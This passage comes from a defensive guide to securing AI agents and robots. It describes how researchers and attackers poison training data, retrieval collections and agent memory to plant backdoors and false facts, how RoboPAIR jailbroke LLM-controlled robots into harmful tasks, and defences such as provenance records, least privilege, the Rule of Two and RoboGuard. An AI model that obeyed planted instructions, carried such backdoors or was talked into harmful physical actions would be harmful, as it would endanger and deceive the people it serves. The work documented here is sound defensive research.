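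$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times20^{k}$$

With one warning, the odds are 0.002, or a chance of about 0.2%. Three warnings raise the odds to 0.8, or a chance of about 44%, at which point opening the windows begins to look sensible.

If one person wrote all three emails, $k$ is still 1. The second and third emails would have arrived whether or not there was a leak, so they add no evidence, and the chance of a leak stays at 0.2%. A criminal can send 100 emails almost as easily as three, so an agent that counted messages would let him control how certain it became.

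A gas detector in the kitchen would give the agent much stronger evidence, and someone who can only send email can't set it off. If its alarm is 1,000 times more likely on a day with a leak than on a day without one, one email and an alarm together raise the odds of a leak to 2 to 1, or a chance of about two in three.

Sources that seem separate can also depend on one another. Thousands of people can repeat a false news report without any of them having seen the event. Two satellite receivers on one ship will probably accept the same false signal, and a second camera will record the same misleading sign. DriveLM used six camera views and a series of questions, but one model answered all the questions and could read the sign as it answered.

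Before combining two sources, a designer should work out what an attacker would have to control to falsify both. To fake a traffic jam, Weckert needed only a handcart of phones. Each phone needed its own SIM card, which made the stunt more expensive but didn't prevent it. Google could look for groups of phones that stay within a metre or two of one another as they move, but bus passengers' phones do that too. A roadside traffic counter would be better evidence because Weckert's phones couldn't affect it.

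### Choosing a check and a fallback

For most of these claims, a designer can find a check that the same attacker couldn't easily influence. The system also needs a safe fallback for when the check contradicts the claim or isn't available.

| Claim | Independent check | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| A sign marks a roof as safe | An obstacle detector that doesn't read text | Choose another landing site |
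| A sign tells a car to drive on | Radar or laser distance measurements | Stay stopped |
| A label identifies a police car | The police force's own tracking system | Ask the drone's operator |
| A receiver gives a position | Motion sensors, landmarks, a trusted map | Slow down and navigate without satellites |
| A map shows a traffic jam | Roadside counters, or a camera on the route | Accept a short detour |
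| An email warns of a gas leak | A gas detector | Contact the owner |

The checks on signs are suggestions based on how the attacks worked. Burbano and colleagues did not measure whether these checks would have stopped any of them. An obstacle detector would have had a good chance of preventing the attack in the robotic car test, since there really was a car ahead. But it would have to be able to stop the robotic car without going through the vision-language model, which could discount the detector's finding, as GPT-4o did with the obstacle it had already identified.

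Trusted maps are most useful for things that don't move. A nautical chart is enough to reject a position that puts a ship at an airport. A road map can list permanent stop signs, so that an autonomous car gives less weight to a sign that isn't on the map. But Burbano and colleagues point out in their slides that not all signs are static, and a worker with a temporary sign may be warning of a hole that appeared that morning. The map's reliability also depends on the people who can edit it.

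A self-driving car can handle many unfamiliar signs by allowing them to make it more cautious but never less cautious. It would slow down for an unverified warning of roadworks, but an unverified sign to proceed could not override a detector that had found pedestrians. Anyone could still delay the car with a handmade sign, which could be expensive for a taxi company but would be much less serious than a collision.

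The safest action isn't always obvious. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going, and a drone making an emergency landing can't wait in the air while someone checks the roof. The designer has to choose a fallback for each situation in advance. Limiting the machine's speed can give it more time to check.

The household agent has the same difficulty with the gas warning, because ignoring a real leak could kill someone, while opening the windows in an empty house could let in a burglar. If the detector is silent, or the house doesn't have one, the agent can pass the warning to the owner at once and leave the windows shut until he replies. The owner should ring the gas company on the number printed on his bill, since whoever wrote a false warning could also have put a false number in the email.

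## Protecting training data, memory and stored documents

A false gas warning usually does its harm on the day it arrives, but it can also do harm months later if the household agent saves the phone number in the email as the gas company's emergency line. If the owner then smells gas and asks whom to call, the agent will give them a criminal's number. Filtering that day's mail would not catch this, because the false number is already in the agent's notes.

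Data poisoning can reach an agent through three kinds of stored data. The first is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the model on text or recordings. The second is the collection of documents that many agents search, such as appliance manuals or a company's help pages. The third is the notes an agent may save about its owner and its earlier work. Most prompt injections last only as long as the conversation, but poisoned data remains until someone removes it.

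| Target | Who could poison it | How long the damage lasts | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone whose text or recordings get into the training data | As long as anyone uses that version of the model | Retrain or replace the model |
| Stored documents | Anyone who can add or edit a document | Until someone deletes or corrects the document | Delete it, along with any copies in the search index |
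| Saved memory | Anyone whose text the agent reads | Until someone deletes the note | Delete the note and everything the agent derived from it |

### What Tay learned

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American woman. Users soon got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 posts. It's unclear how much Tay learned from these users, but people often cite it as a warning against letting a machine learn from strangers.

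Many of Tay's offensive posts were repetitions. A user could write "repeat after me" followed by a slur, and Tay would post the slur. Fortune (2016) attributed at least part of the problem to this repetition, but also quoted an early statement that attributed it to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

Repetition doesn't explain all of Tay's offensive messages. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the bot began by parroting users and later generated offensive messages of its own. This is consistent with Tay learning from its conversations, but it could also have picked up such answers from training text before its release.

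Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, blamed a coordinated attack and a "critical oversight". PCWorld noted that he didn't explain how the attack worked, and that many people believed Tay also learned the phrases it repeated. The flyingpenguin blog post *Repeat After Me* argues instead that the repeating feature was a fixed rule left over from an older open-source chatbot, and that careful testing should have caught it. Microsoft has not confirmed this.

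The repair depends on which explanation is correct. If a fixed rule was to blame, Microsoft could delete it, but if Tay had learned from users' messages, Microsoft would have needed a copy of Tay from before the release or a record of what it had learned from each message.

### 250 planted documents

Someone who poisons training data usually wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model behaves normally the rest of the time, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

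Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained three models in each setting, 72 in all.

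The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but they saw no successful attack with 100. The largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it.

Planting 250 documents was enough to poison both the smallest and the largest model, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Since the planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, that share would be about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. Because the number needed didn't grow with the training data,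 a developer can't counter the poison by adding clean text, and a larger collection gives an attacker more places to plant it.

Filtering can still make the attack more expensive. If a filter removes a share $c$ of the planted documents, an attacker who needs $n$ of them to get through has to plant about

$$\frac{n}{1-c}$$

If $n=250$ poisoned documents must survive filtering for an attack to work, a filter that caught 99% of them would raise the number the attacker has to supply to 25,000. An attacker who can generate documents automatically might produce that many, but would have more trouble getting them all into the collection unnoticed.

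*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's performance on clean text does worsen as the share of corrupted training data grows, roughly following a power law. A developer who watches for such a drop might therefore notice widespread corruption, but would probably miss 250 poisoned documents.

Gibberish is much less dangerous than an agent that unlocks a door. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. They also taught a model to switch from English to German, and used poisoned fine-tuning (later training on a smaller set of examples) to make models comply with harmful requests. The number of planted examples mattered most in those tests too, even when the number of clean fine-tuning examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

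The study didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach one of the largest models a complicated way of stealing data.

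### Backdoors that make an agent act

In a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether a backdoor for a more dangerous behaviour would survive further training. They trained three small models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was planted, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download a program from the attacker's address and run it.

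The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". On a computer that has such folders, the user's own request could set off the backdoor without any action by the attacker.

They also compared two kinds of planted document. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, while others described the connection in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. With the path trigger, the prose documents worked on 92.7% of test requests and the imitation conversations on 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose taught the model a supposed fact that later training never contradicted.

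A request counts as a success in these rates if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The 92.7% rate is for the largest of the three models, which has 4 billion parameters. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The rare string worked on only 10.5% of requests, even with the largest model.

Standard tests would not have exposed the backdoor. Poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on average on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts when the request did not contain the trigger.

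However, 0.1% of this training text is about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 1.4% of requests, again with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single training run with the weaker trigger, so it is weak evidence of what 2,500 documents could do with a file path as the trigger. Still, it suggests that training a model to take a harmful action requires far more poisoned documents than training it to produce gibberish.

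All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the study also can't show whether the necessary number stays constant as developers train on more text. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable because the attack worked better on larger models. Their worry is reasonable, but the largest commercial models are far larger than any they tested.

Planting 500,000 documents would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training collection.

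### Poisoned recordings for robots

Some robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers train these models on recorded demonstrations of tasks. These sets of recordings can be small, and 4% of a set of 500 is only 20 recordings.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, poisoned 4% of the recordings used to train three models. In each poisoned recording, they put an extra object in view, added a code word to the instruction, and replaced the correct movements with those for a different task. The models were meant to work normally until the object and the word appeared together, then carry out the attacker's task.

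In simulation, the three models carried out the attacker's task 58.4% of the time on average, with rates from 10% to 100% depending on the model and the group of tasks. On a real robot arm, with a blue cube as the object, the attack worked half the time. Attacks meant only to make a robot fail succeeded much more reliably, often in over 90% of simulated trials.

*State Backdoor* (2026) describes an attack triggered by a robot arm's starting position rather than by a strange object, so a person would see nothing odd. The attack is meant to make the arm fail its task, for instance by dropping what it is carrying. The attacker has to alter the training recordings and later nudge the arm into the triggering position.

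Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* that poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to hijack a model. In simulation, one model carried out the attacker's movements 86.4% of the time and still completed 95.2% of its ordinary tasks. But the attack changes the training procedure as well as the data, so it is better evidence about the danger of downloading a finished model from a malicious supplier than about the danger of someone adding a few poisoned recordings to an honest company's dataset.

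A company that trains robots can check its data more easily than one that collects web text, because people can watch a few hundred recordings. In the attack by Li and colleagues, the movements didn't match the instruction, so a reviewer who compared the two would have a good chance of noticing. The company should also know who made each recording and check those from outside the company most carefully.

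### Documents the agent looks up

Training is too slow and expensive for facts that change often, so many systems look them up when someone asks a question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software splits the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives those to the model along with the question.

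A planted passage has to meet two conditions. The software must retrieve it, and it must then change the model's answer. The attacker's chance of success is therefore

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{answer changes}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

Suppose an attacker adds a page with a false emergency number to a forum that the household agent searches. If the page is mainly about boilers, the software may never select it for a question about gas leaks. Even if it does, the model may give the correct number from another passage. A defence can make either outcome more likely, for example by ranking unknown sources lower or making the model compare the passages it receives.

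PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack, formulated these two conditions as an optimisation problem, according to *Semantic Chameleon* (2026). *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that it succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. Five documents are about 0.0002% of Natural Questions, a standard test collection of 2,681,468 documents. The share again matters little, because the planted documents compete only for the few top places for one question. If the software retrieves five passages, the attacker's five could fill every place, and the model would receive five sources that agree but were all written by the same person.

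The attacker has to predict the question, which is easy for "What is the gas company's emergency number?" but hard for most of what a family asks. Real systems may also process documents in ways that simple tests leave out. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) cites a June 2026 study on how poisoned text can fail after retrieval, when a system splits documents into chunks and reranks the results. However, *Semantic Chameleon* summarises a benchmark that tested 13 attacks against seven defences on five collections, and combined defences did better than single ones but still left some risk.

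Published success rates for these attacks are hard to compare. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) counts an attack as successful if the software retrieves at least one planted document, although retrieval is only the first condition for the attack to work. A useless system can also have a low attack success rate, since one that answered "I don't know" to everything would never give the attacker's answer. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) is about this kind of gap between the measured rate and real protection. A buyer should ask how often the system gave the correct answer while under attack.

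Many defences, including *RAGuard* (2026), which targets false claims in stored documents, also assume that the collection contains a correct document. RAGuard's tests poisoned 5–30% of the collection, far more than PoisonedRAG needed, and didn't cover attempts to bury good documents under irrelevant ones. The household's owner can help by adding the most important facts himself, such as the emergency number from a printed gas bill, and marking them so that a forum page can't override them.

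### Notes that the agent saves

An agent writes its own memory, so an attacker doesn't need access to where it is stored and only has to get the agent to read and save malicious content. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) calls this sleeper memory poisoning because the saved content influences later conversations.

*Beyond Prompt Injection*, a 2026 article by Faizan for the security company Forcepoint, gives the example of a travel assistant that reads a web page about bad weather. Hidden text on the page presents a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, its user asks for help with a cancelled flight, and the assistant recommends the fake company.

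Faizan also published a short program that simulates the attack, which he describes as a concept rather than a full attack scenario. The program contains no language model and only copies sentences that match certain patterns into a file and later prints them, so it illustrates the sequence of events but not how often a real assistant would save the text. However, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that memory poisoning had already worked against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

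Companies are already trying a milder version of memory poisoning for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and none appeared to be criminal. Free tools for making such links had helped the practice spread.

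The links were often behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included whole paragraphs of marketing copy.

Microsoft counted businesses' attempts to influence assistants' memories, but did not report how many assistants saved the text. It said the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

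The buttons also get around a common defence, used in designs such as CaMeL, which protects the planner by showing it only the owner's request. Here the stranger's words arrive as that request. An assistant should therefore treat text from a link as untrusted, show it to the user before running it, and save nothing because of it. A biased recommendation for a recipe site might do a household little harm, but the same kind of link could plant a false contact for its bank.

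### Keeping stored data clean

The household agent's note from March, that the cleaner comes on Fridays and has no key, shows what a safer memory would need. Before saving anything, the software should attach a record like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | The cleaner comes on Fridays and has no key |
| Source | Email from an unknown address, 9 March |
| Saved while | Summarising the day's mail |
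| Confirmed by the owner | No |
| Later notes based on it | Weekly schedule, 14 March |

A note's provenance is the record of its source. Ordinary software has to write this record, because planted text could cause the model to enter a false source. The owner can then protect the memory in several steps.

1. Quarantine new entries. The agent may show the owner an unconfirmed note, but can't use it to decide anything.
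2. Restrict who can write. The component that reads mail may propose a note, while only the owner's app can save one about payments, contacts or who may enter the house.
3. Ask for confirmation of lasting rules. The request should show where the note came from, since the owner may believe that the cleaner has no key but will wonder why a stranger is the one saying so.
4. Keep old versions of the memory, so that the owner can go back to one from before the attack.
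5. Trace and delete. When a source turns out to be false, remove its notes and everything based on them.

Quarantine needs a way to pick out suspicious notes, or the owner will have to review all of them. Faizan suggests a risk score. A note gains 30 points for phrases such as "from now on", 30 for an unfamiliar contact or web address, 40 if it contradicts an existing note, and 20 if it concerns something sensitive such as banking. The contradiction check is probably the most useful, because an attacker can easily drop the suspicious phrases but can't replace the gas company's real number without contradicting the existing note.

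Such scores can also produce many false positives. Faizan's sample program uses a simpler version. It gives every unconfirmed note 25 points, adds 25 if the note contains a word such as "contact" or "support", and blocks the note at 50. It would block "The school's contact is Mrs Lane". The software should ask for the family's approval only when a note could lead it to open a door, move money or redirect a call, so that the requests don't tire them.

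Old versions help only if they go back far enough. If the owner discovers the false note about the cleaner on 20 May, a 30-day history goes back only to 20 April, but the note dates from 9 March. Memory is mostly text and takes little space, so the household could easily keep a year of old versions. Restoring the version from 8 March would also remove ten weeks of good notes, which the software could add back if it had recorded their sources.

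Tracing works like CaMeL's labels, since each note inherits the sources of the notes it was made from. If $s$ is the false email, the software deletes every note $n$ for which

$$s\in\text{sources}(n)$$

This would catch the weekly schedule as well as the original note. It stops being useful if the agent rewrites its whole memory into one summary every night, because the summary then derives from every source and the owner would have to delete all of it. An agent that keeps separate notes is easier to repair.

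The same steps apply to stored documents, with a few additions. Anyone who deletes a page must also remove it from the search index and any saved answers. When a wrong answer has no obvious cause, investigators can use methods like the one in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) to look for the planted text that produced it. A log of the passages used for each answer would give them somewhere to start.

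To deal with memory that may already be poisoned, Microsoft advises users to look through the saved entries in their assistant's settings, delete any they don't recognise, and consider clearing the memory after clicking a suspicious link. It also gives companies search queries that find links to AI assistants containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". These searches show who received or clicked such a link, but someone still has to check each assistant's memory.

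### When the poison is in the weights

A developer who discovers a planted document can remove it from the training data, but the model has already learned from it, and its weights contain no separate entry to delete. The surest repair is to retrain from a copy saved before the model was trained on the document, which can be extremely expensive. More training on clean data may weaken a backdoor, but the backdoors in agents built by Hu and colleagues survived three further stages of such training.

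Developers therefore have to put most of their defenses in place before training. They can prefer known sources, give anonymous web text less weight, and record where each file came from. The record needs more than a web address because, in a known attack on image collections, the attacker buys expired addresses and puts different pictures there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images on the web, this way for around $60. If the list also included a digital fingerprint of each file, a developer's software could reject any that had changed, though it would also reject pictures that a website had only resized.

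Hu and colleagues doubt that filtering can be reliable enough, since their planted documents read like ordinary technical writing. They consider it more practical to check an agent's intended actions before it takes them. A household has fewer options still, because it can't inspect a commercial model's training data, but it can avoid models from unknown suppliers and keep the previous version in case a new one misbehaves.

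### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require some of this work. High-risk AI systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or ready-made components used in training (model poisoning). For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, providers must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

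The Act's definition of data poisoning covers only training data, not an agent's saved notes or the documents the agent looks up, although the general duty to resist outside manipulation seems broad enough to include them. The words "where appropriate" leave providers considerable room to decide which measures they need.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and the later one is for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. An assistant that reads a family's mail and turns down the heating would probably not fall in either category, so its owner would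 have to ask the vendor how it protects stored data.

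## Limiting, confirming and undoing actions

Some malicious instructions will get through every defence described so far, and a model may carry a backdoor that nobody has found. The household agent's owner should therefore assume that the agent will sometimes try to do the wrong thing. He can limit what it can access and do, make the most serious actions wait for his approval, and prepare to undo the rest.

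### The fewest permissions that will do

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. An agent that summarises mail needs permission to read it, but not to send or delete anything. An agent that runs the heating can do its job with permission to set temperatures between 16 and 21 degrees, and without permission to turn the heating off. The thermostat, rather than the model, should enforce that range.

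The agent in OpenAI's browser Atlas can work in a "logged out mode", without the user's credentials, so a malicious page can't use it to get into their accounts. In *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a series of blog posts, Willison praises this mode but finds the logged-in one scary. OpenAI's security chief recommended logged-in mode for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, which leaves users to judge which tasks and sites qualify.

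Removing a permission altogether can also stop legitimate work. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that help run computer networks and read tickets, alerts and chat messages, some of which contained planted instructions or false claims that a manager had approved a change. In 240 attacked runs with three small models, agents that did whatever the model chose took an unsafe action 82.5% of the time. Banning the tool that changes network settings cut this to 5%, but also blocked every change that staff had approved.

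A third arrangement allowed a proposed change only if the device, the new settings and the time all matched a separate approval record. None of the 240 attacks succeeded, and all the approved changes went ahead, although the test included only ten approved changes. The result depends on attackers being unable to alter the approval record.

The household could keep a similar record as a list of expected visits in the owner's app. The lock would open for a plumber only if the list included a plumber's visit for that hour. Someone could claim by email that the owner had agreed to a visit, but the email couldn't add that visit to the list.

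### Spending and rate limits

A spending limit puts a ceiling on the loss. If the agent may spend up to $L$ on each purchase and make $n$ purchases a day, and the owner takes $d$ days to notice a problem, he can lose at most

$$L\times n\times d$$

At £50 per purchase and three purchases a day, a week's delay would allow £1,050 of spending. A monthly cap of £200 would reduce the total to £200, or £400 if the week ran across the end of a month.

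Limits on messages can stop an attack from spreading. The self-forwarding email that Greshake and colleagues tested went to its victim's contacts. If each hijacked agent forwards such an email to $m$ people, and a share $q$ of them have agents that obey it, each hijacked agent hijacks $mq$ others on average. With 200 contacts and a share of 2%, $mq$ is 4, and the attack grows quickly. If the agent can send only 20 messages before someone notices, $mq$ is 0.4, and the attack dies out. A cap of 20 messages a day would not be enough if the owner took ten days to notice, because the agent could still email all 200 contacts.

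Rate limits do little for the front door, since a burglar needs it open only once.

### Fifty taxis on a dead-end street

Large numbers of requests can also do harm, even when each one is genuine. *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025) reported a prank that the software engineer Riley Walz said he had organised in San Francisco in July 2025. Fifty people went to the city's longest dead-end street at dusk and ordered Waymo driverless taxis at the same time. Nobody got in. The cars left after about ten minutes, and Waymo charged a $5 no-show fee. It eventually disabled all rides within two blocks until the morning.

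These details come from Walz. Waymo did not respond to Hong's request for comment for *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (2026). Hong uses the prank to argue that robotaxis need better cybersecurity, but by Walz's account, people ordered the cars to a public street through the normal service without breaking into anything, so stronger passwords or better-protected vehicles would have made no difference.

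Limiting how many cars could head for one small street would have helped. Walz compared the prank to the end of a big concert, when the same limit would inconvenience hundreds of honest customers. The company can't tell why people want cars, so the limit should depend on how many the street can hold. A higher no-show fee would also discourage imitators, because at $5 per car the whole prank cost about $250 and left everyone within two blocks without the service overnight.

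### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some permissions are fairly safe separately but dangerous together. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identified three that together let an attacker steal data from an agent. The agent can read text written by the attacker, access private data, and communicate with the outside world. The attacker can then write instructions for the agent to send him the data. Besides sending email, the agent can do this by loading an image from the attacker's server with the stolen text in the web address, which the attacker can read in the server's logs.

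Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea, but its three properties are broader.

| | Willison's lethal trifecta | Meta's wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | Exposure to untrusted content | "An agent can process untrustworthy inputs" |
| B | Access to private data | "An agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data" |
| C | Outward communication that could carry stolen data | "An agent can change state or communicate externally" |

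Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task requires all three, the agent needs supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check.

Willison welcomed the rule because his own covered only data theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads a stranger's text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can't change anything important. Meta nevertheless replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

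The household agent has all three properties, so by Willison's test, a stranger's email could make it send the family's calendar to a burglar. The test doesn't cover the email that makes the agent open a window, because no data leaves the house. Meta's test covers this case, since the window motor is a sensitive system and opening the window changes its state.

To satisfy Meta's rule, the owner has to remove A, B or C. If he removes A, the agent reads mail only from people he trusts, such as close friends in Meta's example. A criminal can still take over a friend's account, and the agent can no longer read mail from a new plumber. If he removes B, the agent can search the web for a plumber but can't see his mail or control his house. If he removes C, the agent can read his mail and draft replies, but he has to send them himself.

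He could also run three agents, each with a different pair. This helps only if the agents don't pass strangers' text, or summaries of it, to one another. Meta also allows an agent to switch pairs during a session. For example, it could read about burglar alarms on the web, then permanently lose its outward connection before opening the file with the alarm code.

Limiting the rule to a session leaves a gap, because saved notes, like the false one about the cleaner, remain after the session ends. An agent that reads such notes still has property A, even if it hasn't opened any mail that day.

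Neither rule prevents false answers. An agent that can only read and advise may still give the owner a criminal's phone number as the gas company's. Meta says its rule doesn't cover misinformation in the agent's replies, the agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and calls it a supplement to least privilege. An agent that takes orders only from its owner satisfies both rules, but it can still let the pipes freeze if the owner asks for something unwise.

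### Robots talked into harmful tasks

The person giving the orders may also want to do harm. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model does something it was trained to refuse. It requires no planted text, because the user makes the request directly, and authentication doesn't stop a user with a valid account.

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tested RoboPAIR, an automated jailbreaking method, on three systems. One was NVIDIA's self-driving model Dolphins, which made driving plans for short video clips. The others were a Clearpath Jackal ground robot with GPT-4o as its planner and Unitree's Go2 robot dog, which used GPT-3.5. The models generally refused direct requests for harmful tasks, such as colliding with a person, but RoboPAIR's success rate often reached 100%.

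The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) notes that such attacks require a lot of computing and considerable access to the model. This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers could reach the robot dog only through voice commands, and in later tests each RoboPAIR attack took only 15 queries to a language model.

Those later tests were of RoboGuard, a separate safety check that Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built to sit between a robot's planner and its motors. It works in three steps:

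1. The designer writes general rules in ordinary language. The tests used three, which were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically, and to avoid hazardous areas.
2. A second language model applies these rules to the robot's current map of places and objects. It never sees the user's request, so the user can't talk it round.
3. Ordinary software compares the robot's plan with the resulting exact rules. If the plan breaks one, the software rejects it and keeps the robot to behaviour that the rules allow.

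Suppose the map shows a child asleep in the hall, and the user has asked the robot to charge through it. The second model might write

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{hall})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\neg$ means "not". The plan includes going to the hall, so the software rejects it, however cleverly the user worded the request.

The researchers tested seven harmful tasks in simulation, each worded in ten ways and tried in three kinds of environment. The table shows how often the robot's plan was harmful.

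| Request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard jailbreak wording | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with full access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not applicable | 5.2% |

The paper's summary gives the rate with RoboGuard as below 3%, but that figure excludes the attackers who knew most about RoboGuard. On a real Jackal robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. A true success rate of about 8% could still produce no successes in 35 attempts. The robot also completed every safe task, but the researchers tried only ten kinds, so RoboGuard may block more legitimate work than the tests suggest.

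The software in the third step reliably enforces the exact rules, so the remaining failures came from the second model, which sometimes wrote the wrong ones. To write the right rules, it had to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon. RoboGuard also relies on an accurate map, which a misleading sign or a false position could corrupt. In one physical test, the map showed no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore and wrote a rule against approaching a person only after the robot had found one. In a fast vehicle, there would be much less time to add such a rule.

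Fixed rules can also protect the household from its owner's mistakes. In the case of the frozen pipes, a thermostat that always heats rooms below 5 degrees would have helped only for a while, because the heat would have escaped through the open windows. The window motors therefore need a rule to close them in freezing weather. The owner may have a good reason to leave the house cold, if he has drained the pipes, for example. A physical button on the thermostat would let him override the rule without making the override available by email.

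### Asking the owner

For some actions, the agent should stop and ask the owner for confirmation. The request should state the action and what prompted it, as in "Unlock the front door on Wednesday from 14:00 to 14:15, because of an email from an address you have never written to." A generic request such as "Allow the assistant to continue?" gives the owner nothing to judge. Ordinary software, not the model, should write the request from the command and its recorded sources, which CaMeL's labels could supply.

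To avoid tiring the owner, the agent should ask only about actions that are serious or hard to undo.

| Action | Can the owner undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the heating down | Yes | A fixed range |
| Delete an email | Yes, if it goes to a bin first | Keep the bin for 30 days |
| Reply to a known contact | No, though most replies do little harm | A daily limit |
| Pay a new firm | Sometimes | Ask, then hold the payment for an hour |
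| Unlock the front door | No | Ask every time |

Professional reviewers can run out of time as well. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars needed human help at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted in Fortune (2025), explained that such cars generally stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure. He blamed an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't deal with so many requests, and saw no apparent failure in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service sooner. An attacker could cause a similar overload on purpose, so a system needs a safe default for requests that nobody answers, such as keeping the front door shut.

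Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning but doesn't estimate how often this happens. The overall approval rate wouldn't show this, because careful users also approve nearly everything when nearly all requests are legitimate. A better measure is how often users approve occasional test requests that they should refuse, such as one to unlock the door for a firm they have never hired. If a user approves this request, the software records the mistake and leaves the door locked.

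Suppose he approves six of 20 test requests, or 30%. If one planted email in ten gets as far as asking him to unlock the door, the door opens for about 3% of them:

$$0.1\times0.3=0.03$$

With only twenty tests, his true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Real attacks may also be harder to spot than the tests, for instance if one arrives on a day when he is expecting a plumber.

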